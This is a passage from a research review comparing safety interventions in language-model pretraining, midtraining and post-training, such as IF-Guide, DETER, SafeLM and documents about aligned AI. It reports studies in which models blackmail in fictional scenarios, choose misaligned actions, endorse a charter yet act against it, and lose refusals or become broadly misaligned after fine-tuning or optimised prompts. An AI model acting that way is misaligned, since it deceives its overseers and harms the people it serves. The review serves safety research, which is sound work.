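| Penalise the selected tokens (λ = 1) | 0.085 | 21.88 |

Ignoring the tokens achieved almost two-thirds of the total reduction without reducing fluency. The penalty achieved the rest and raised perplexity by about 5%. Much of IF-Guide's advantage over filtering therefore comes from choosing better targets, and a developer who cared most about fluency could leave out the penalty.

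The method is also sensitive to its settings. With λ above 1, training broke down and the model repeated tokens indefinitely, as one might expect from a penalty without a lower limit. Toxicity probability was 0.43 without neighbouring tokens and 0.45 with two on each side, both worse than after ordinary toxicity filtering. Coalson and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings on the same test they report, so the result for the best combination is probably somewhat too favourable.

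### IF-Guide against filtering and DPO

Coalson and colleagues pretrained four models, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, each on a billion tokens of web text repeated four times. They fine-tuned the largest model in the study, Pythia-2.8B, from its published parameters rather than pretraining it. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B on RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

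| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word filtering | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.138 | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.038 | 0.020 | not reported | 47.4% |

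IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than either filter or DPO did. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) came closest, but unlike IF-Guide it requires extra computation when generating text. IF-Guide and RAD also work well together.

Detoxify, the classifier that scored the output, had also sorted the completions that IF-Guide used to find its targets, and those completions came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. With a different classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity, IF-Guide still came first but by a much smaller margin, with a toxicity probability of 0.230, compared with 0.278 for RAD, 0.406 for DPO and 0.410 for toxicity filtering. On BOLD, a benchmark about demographic bias, DPO had a lower toxicity probability than IF-Guide in three of the four models. That comparison favours DPO, because its preference data came from Wikipedia, like BOLD's prompts, but the result still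 suggests that each method does best on text like its own training examples. DPO used the preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for GPT-2, so we can infer little from this comparison about the much larger safety training that companies use.

IF-Guide can reduce fluency substantially. Perplexity rose by 4% in Pythia-160M, 19% in Pythia-1B and 29% in Llama-3.2-1B. Pythia-1B with IF-Guide predicted ordinary text less well than the untreated Pythia-410M, a model less than half its size. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models were affected more because they had too little training data, and expect the problem to shrink in real pretraining. That is possible, but in their experiments the increase in perplexity grew with model size.

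Fine-tuning with the same penalised loss largely avoided this drawback. Fine-tuning on up to 800 million further tokens cut toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, close to the results from pretraining, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Pythia-2.8B improved the most. These results favour applying the penalty after pretraining, which makes IF-Guide a post-hoc method, when the aim is to reduce toxicity in a model that stays under its developer's control. Pretraining with the penalty would need some other advantage to be preferable, such as a reduction in toxicity that lasts longer under later fine-tuning, which Coalson and colleagues did not test.

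Scoring the training data takes the most computation. Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one H100 processor to score a billion tokens. Using the smaller Pythia-160M instead, with faster arithmetic, reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens it selected worked about as well for the larger models. At that rate, scoring a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take 75,000 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford. But nobody knows whether such a small model would find the right tokens for one with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Coalson and colleagues say the method is not yet practical at that scale.

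Coalson and colleagues also examined how the penalty changed Pythia-1B internally. On prompts where the untreated model wrote a toxic word next, they used the logit lens to read the prediction at each layer. The average probability of toxic tokens never exceeded 0.004 in the IF-Guide model. With DPO, it rose through the layers much as in the untreated model and fell only slightly in the last three. They conclude that their models lack toxic representations, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. When they shifted the IF-Guide model's final activations far enough against its toxicity direction, it produced toxic output on every prompt. They reasonably interpret this as a learned direction that suppresses toxicity, but a model with nothing toxic to suppress should not respond that way. The penalty may have suppressed the capability more thoroughly than DPO does without removing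 it.

Optimised prompts succeeded 22% of the time against the IF-Guide version of Pythia-410M, compared with 39% to 43% for the untreated and DPO versions. Each figure is based on only 100 prompts.

### DETER and gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested how long a penalty lasts, using medical knowledge as their target. They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the top-ranked ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. The most medical of these, making up 5% of the original corpus, became negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on them:

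θ′ = θ + c · η · ∇L(medical documents; θ)

Gradient ascent adds the gradient instead of subtracting it as ordinary training does, which raises the loss and makes the documents less likely under the model. Here η is the current pretraining learning rate, and c makes the ascent steps bigger. The value of c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The real optimiser also rescales the gradient. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

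Filtering the training data and selecting negative examples need different thresholds, because the errors have different consequences. The filter removed 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. For the negative examples, Glarou and Jaggi chose a threshold at which 94% of the selected documents were medical, and accepted that it missed about half of the medical documents. The filter kept most of those out of the training data anyway.

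They then fine-tuned each finished model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted how many tokens it needed to match a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus at predicting such papers. The post-hoc unlearning method was RMU, which disrupts a trained model's internal states on the target subject. The last three columns show the average increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, relative to the unfiltered model and measured before fine-tuning.

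| Method, 1.03 billion parameters | Tokens to regain medical loss | Medicine | Biology | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering and post-hoc unlearning | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone and nine times as many as token filtering. Unlearning initially raised the medical loss even more, but fine-tuning quickly reversed the increase, so a high loss before fine-tuning does not reliably predict how long protection will last.

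Knowledge of biology, a related subject, also declined. In the largest model, the biology loss rose by 0.59, which makes each token of a correct answer about 1.8 times less likely, assuming natural logarithms. The medicine loss rose by 4.09, which makes each token about 60 times less likely. Filtering alone raised the largest model's biology loss by 0.44, so the ascent steps added relatively little. In the smallest model, they doubled the increase from 0.49 to 1.01. These figures measure the probability of correct answers, and Glarou and Jaggi don't report how many biology questions the models would get wrong.

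The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from applying the same gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining. With 521 million parameters, DETER needed 13.5 times as many tokens as filtering, while the post-hoc version needed only 1.06 times as many and reduced general ability by a similar amount. The post-hoc version also raised the loss on PubMed text far less. During pretraining, 50 ordinary steps follow each ascent step and can repair the damage to other subjects, which probably allows the ascent to go much further. This may also explain why plain gradient ascent did better than six gentler objectives, even though its formula doesn't limit the ascent.

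Optimisers use running averages of past gradients to choose each update. DETER keeps one set of averages for ordinary training and another for gradient ascent. When the two shared a set in the smallest model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, with no gain in resistance. Keeping separate sets increases training memory by a third to a half.

### Twenty times a small number

The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining. They equal roughly 1.5 million words, or 15 long novels. Training on that much text is a small obstacle for anyone who can fine-tune a model, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms.

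The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained withstood about 150 times as many tokens, but the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about narrow, specialised biology, whereas a model can get better at predicting PubMed papers partly by picking up their style. When the 521-million-parameter DETER model's loss on PubMed text had recovered, its loss on medical questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's. But the model with token filtering had almost the same gap, 2.34, when its PubMed loss recovered, which took about a ninth as many tokens.

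When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, DETER lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions in the two largest models. DETER still did better than document filtering. They suggest combining ascent steps with token filtering, which seems the natural next step because the two methods address different parts of the problem.

Encouragingly, DETER multiplied the tokens needed after filtering by 3, 4, 14 and 20 as the models grew. But each size had only one pretraining run, and the largest model used a different ascent strength, so this is weak evidence that the trend would continue in models a hundred times larger.

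### What a test on toxicity would have to show

O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to protect less well against toxicity than against specialised facts. Gradient ascent may have the same weakness. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reports that an unlearning objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3% in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective aimed at toxicity directions in several layers reduced it by 6% to 24%. Both are post-hoc methods that act on internal states, so gradient ascent during pretraining could still succeed, but these results are a good reason not to assume that it will.

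IF-Guide shows that a penalty can make a small model much less toxic, and DETER shows that a penalty can slow the return of knowledge. To test whether a penalty can also slow the return of toxicity, researchers would have to pretrain matched models on text filtered for toxicity, with and without gradient ascent steps on the removed text, and then fine-tune both. The penalised model should need many more toxic examples than the other to become as toxic as a model trained on unfiltered text. It should also stay less toxic after fine-tuning on harmless data, which is the more common case. Researchers should score the models' output with a classifier that was not used to select the training text.

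The test would also need harmless text that is similar to the target, as an equivalent of biology. For toxicity, this includes counterspeech, news reports about abuse, reclaimed slurs and African American English, which classifiers often mistake for hate. Gradient ascent on wrongly flagged documents would train the model against the way some people ordinarily write, which is worse than leaving their text out.

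Neither study measured whether an instruction-tuned model refuses harmful requests, so harmful compliance would have to be tested in a separate experiment. A first check for toxicity would be easier, because Coalson and colleagues already have models pretrained with and without the penalty. They could fine-tune both on toxic text and count the tokens, as Glarou and Jaggi did for medicine.

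## When to intervene, and whether the gains last

DETER's gradient ascent gave far more protection when applied during pretraining than afterward, but the best time to add or rewrite text may be different. Developers could start changing the text at the first token, wait until pretraining is well under way, or do it in *midtraining*, a shorter stage in which a pretrained model trains on a more selective set of documents before it learns to follow instructions. The choice depends partly on how much of the benefit lasts through post-training, which for commercial models usually includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

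### Four start times

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares four schedules for SafeLM's interventions, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens and then switched to the SafeLM mixture. The fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which start time gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, the decoding method that uses the harmfulness tag.

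| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The safe-only base model was the least safe under ordinary sampling, but the best time to switch is less certain. The abstract gives 20% to 60% as the best range and says the benefit is clearest after harmless fine-tuning. On that test, however, the main text favours starting at about 20%, and a chart caption favours 0% or 20%. The results therefore give little reason to wait until 60% if developers expect customers to fine-tune the model.

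The researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first. Safety text introduced too early might teach it shallow rules, while what it learns from later safety text can build on stable representations and may be harder to remove. SafeBeam, by contrast, depends on accurate estimates of when the harmfulness tag will appear, and an early start gives the model more practice at predicting it.

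The explanation for SafeBeam has better evidence than the one for ordinary sampling, which nobody has tested directly. A linear probe on the final layer separated safe from unsafe web pages most accurately in the models trained with tags from the start. But the model that represented harm best was not the least likely to produce it, which fits the view that tags work mainly as a built-in filter.

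Starting early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% when the intervention started at 0% of pretraining and 36.1% when the model was trained only on safe text. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. That gap may reflect familiarity with the test's format rather than knowledge, since the models were given no examples and SafeLM's dialogues contain many questions and answers. When Maini and colleagues tested their own models on TriviaQA, the safe-only model did slightly better than the one trained with rewritten text.

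### A later start also means less safety text

Changing the start time also changed how much of the SafeLM mixture each model trained on:

| Start | Safe text only | SafeLM mixture | Mixture compared with a start at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion tokens | 100% |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens | 80% |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens | 40% |
| Never | 600 billion tokens | 0 | 0% |

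The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that more safety text did not consistently make the models safer. Amount alone therefore can't explain the results if more is always better, but it could if an intermediate amount is best. Li and colleagues found such a pattern with 4chan text, where toxicity after steering was lowest when the posts made up 10% of the data. A model that mixed 40% as much safety text evenly through pretraining might have done as well as the one whose safety text began 60% of the way through.

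Every model that received the interventions kept receiving them until the end of pretraining, so the results can't show whether early safety text has a lasting effect. To separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, researchers would have to give several models the same safety text and vary whether it comes at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining.

The study also appears to have used a single pretraining run for each setting. The error ranges on its charts come from sampling the same model five times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs.

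### Text about AI after four million examples

Tice and colleagues gave their 6.9-billion-parameter models much longer post-training. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations, using every conversation twice, then applied DPO with about 270,000 preference pairs. Their test measures how often a model chooses the misaligned action when given two options, not toxicity or harmful compliance.

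The table shows the share of misaligned choices in the scenarios that the added documents covered. The last column gives this share when a prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
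| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a lasting effect. The base model trained with them had a rate 36 percentage points lower than the one trained on ordinary web text, and the difference was still about 22 points after post-training. Its own rate rose slightly, from 9% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to their post-training data, whose safety examples mostly concern misuse and toxicity rather than deception or the pursuit of power.

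That mismatch also made the gap more likely to last. Post-training would probably narrow a difference in toxicity or harmful compliance much more, because it targets those behaviours directly. SafeLM's attack success rate, for example, was about 15 points below the standard model's before safety post-training and less than one point below afterwards.

Ordinary models can reach similar rates without the added documents. OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose post-training recipe Tice and colleagues largely copied, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time without the prompt. Its predecessor, OLMo-2 7B, did so 17.3% of the time without the prompt and 7.7% with it. These models differ in their pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues left out the recipe's reinforcement learning stage, so the comparison can't show which part made the difference.

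Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the documents, while avoiding part of the problem with the start-time study. Two models trained on the same 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI. One received them throughout a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, and the other received them in a final stage of one billion tokens added afterwards. After post-training, the first model had a misalignment rate of 24.2% and the second 15.2%. Adding the documents in the final stage worked better either because they came last or because they made up half of the text in that stage. The 15.2% rate was close to the 13.2% of the model that had trained on about 11 times as many such tokens from the start.

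Timing mattered even more for documents about misaligned AI. They lowered the post-trained model's rate to 26.9% when spread through all of pretraining, but raised it to 45.7% when added in the last billion tokens. Developers who keep harmful text so that post-training can suppress harmful output more easily should therefore be careful about adding that text late.

Further training on harmless data did not undo these effects. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. This is evidence against the idea that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. But the rate also held steady in the model trained on ordinary text, so the test doesn't show that safety learned in pretraining lasts longer than safety learned afterwards.

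All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations), and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against this.

### Reinforcement learning

The largest open question about these results is how reinforcement learning affects them, since Tice and colleagues did not include it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

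The copies still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios from the original study, though by less than before. On most tests of open-ended chat, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores. Both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents, which suggests that training on text about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. On tests of the model as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

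Two months later, Anthropic's researchers reached a more favourable conclusion in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems that act admirably. Training on a large set of such documents reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve during that stage.

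The two companies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. OpenAI also found that the model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, one of only two chat tests where the choice of documents made a clear difference. The documents differed too. Anthropic's were about Claude specifically, while OpenAI's were stories about various fictional AI systems. Later training may preserve a described character more easily if the model is learning to play that character, but neither company tested this explanation.

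Like pretraining and midtraining, post-training on good data can produce large, broad and lasting gains. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to someone facing an ethical dilemma. Misaligned actions across three fictional test scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%, although the conversations were quite unlike those scenarios. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data.

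### How little it takes to override midtraining

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair but sometimes costly charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

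When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its midtraining documents had described the charter. But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the rate dropped to 13%. Those examples contained between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), compared with 190 million in the midtraining documents. The initial effect of the documents agrees with *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on the documents a model saw beforehand.

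The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation as often as before, but its behaviour had changed. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change. Similarly, fine-tuning on harmless data can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its knowledge of harm.

This was a demanding test, because only the 164 examples showed which motive should take priority, and a model that learns from examples ought to be influenced by them. Most settings also had only one training run. Even so, 2% is a small proportion, and commercial training data is likely to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's intentions.

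Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining on the charter increased charter-following choices by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

Midtraining did help with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules but included no examples of dispatchers following them. Help with undemonstrated rules matters for preventing harmful compliance because developers can't demonstrate a refusal for every possible request.

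Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the answers of a larger one, could weaken or strengthen these gains. Facts that a developer filtered out of the smaller model's pretraining data might return through the larger model's answers. The smaller model might also learn some of the larger one's refusals, but only if the training answers include them. Developers would need to test the smaller model separately.

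### How far these models are from deployed ones

Most evidence on pretraining interventions comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use:

| Intervention | Parameters of the largest model |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | 124 million |
| Adding 4chan text | About 1 billion |
| IF-Guide, during pretraining | About 1 billion |
| DETER | 1.03 billion |
| Toxicity filtering of C4 and the Pile | 1.5 billion |
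| SafeLM and the four start times | 1.7 billion |
| Token filtering | 1.8 billion |
| Safety reflections | 4 billion |
| Filtering out dangerous biology | 6.9 billion |
| Documents about AI | 6.9 billion |
| Instructions in plain English (INST) | 8.3 billion |
| Documents about a fictional charter, midtraining only | 110 billion |

The 110-billion-parameter model is 13 times the size of the largest model in the table pretrained with an intervention, and 65 times the size of SafeLM. The difference in computation is even greater, because developers usually train larger models on more text. Training a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 500 times as much computation as training Tice and colleagues' models, which they describe as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest production models. Google's PaLM 2, which used control tokens in part of its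 pretraining data, is a partial exception, but it is several years old.

Among the small models, the effect of model size varied by method. The benefits of token filtering and DETER grew with size, but IF-Guide's damage to fluency mostly grew too, and the advantage of adding safety reflections to pretraining shrank on a classification test. These trends don't support a single prediction about whether the methods will become more or less useful at commercial scale.

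### What developers disclose

Beam's developers named the kinds of material they filtered, but O'Brien and colleagues complained that leading companies give few details of their filtering. Anthropic has been more specific about adding text. Kutasov and colleagues say that the company aligns Claude by training it on documents about its constitution, then by supervised fine-tuning on good answers to difficult questions and reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings. The documents are meant to shape Claude's conduct, especially when it acts as an agent, so their use doesn't show that Anthropic relies on pretraining to reduce toxic language.

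OpenAI called its midtraining results preliminary. Its researchers studied midtraining because developers can try it with less risk than a change to pretraining, so they are more likely to adopt it. That seems right, given the cost of a bad pretraining run.

### When the policy changes

A pretraining run builds in the policy that developers had when they prepared the data. If they later decide that a model should refuse a new kind of request, they can pretrain again, add documents to the existing base model and repeat post-training, or update a guard classifier. Tice and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the computation for a model of 6.9 billion parameters:

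| Response to a new policy | Training to repeat | Approximate processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain again | Pretraining and post-training | 20,000 |
| Add documents to the base model | One billion tokens, then post-training | 200 |
| Update a guard | The guard only | 20 |

The first figure, about $35,000 per model, is the researchers' estimate. The second scales that down to the number of tokens involved and adds their time for DPO. The third assumes a guard model with 4 billion parameters, 1.2 million examples of 1,000 tokens each and the same processing speed. None of the figures includes the work of writing new documents or examples.

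Developers who pretrain again may also have to label the corpus again. At the same speed, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters would need roughly 400 processor-hours to score 550 billion tokens, and a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 4,800. Rewriting the pages that the new policy covers would take more processor time. Developers could avoid much of this work by keeping the old scores and checking only documents on the affected subject, as long as the earlier labels were detailed enough to identify those documents.

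As models grow, retraining them takes increasingly more compute than updating a guard, which can stay the same size. However, a guard adds computation to every request, while rewritten pretraining text adds none once the model is in use. Building a policy into pretraining is easier to justify if the policy rarely changes, such as refusing to help with chemical weapons. Rules about elections or medical advice may differ between countries and customers, and a separate pretraining run for each version would be impractical.

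Relaxing a policy can also be difficult. An operator can raise a guard's threshold or remove a category from its policy, but a model that never learned a subject needs further training before it can answer questions about it. Anthropic studied a possible solution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The method confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model, which developers can switch on or off. Developers could then give approved users access to a subject without training a second model, but would presumably still have to decide before pretraining which subjects to separate.
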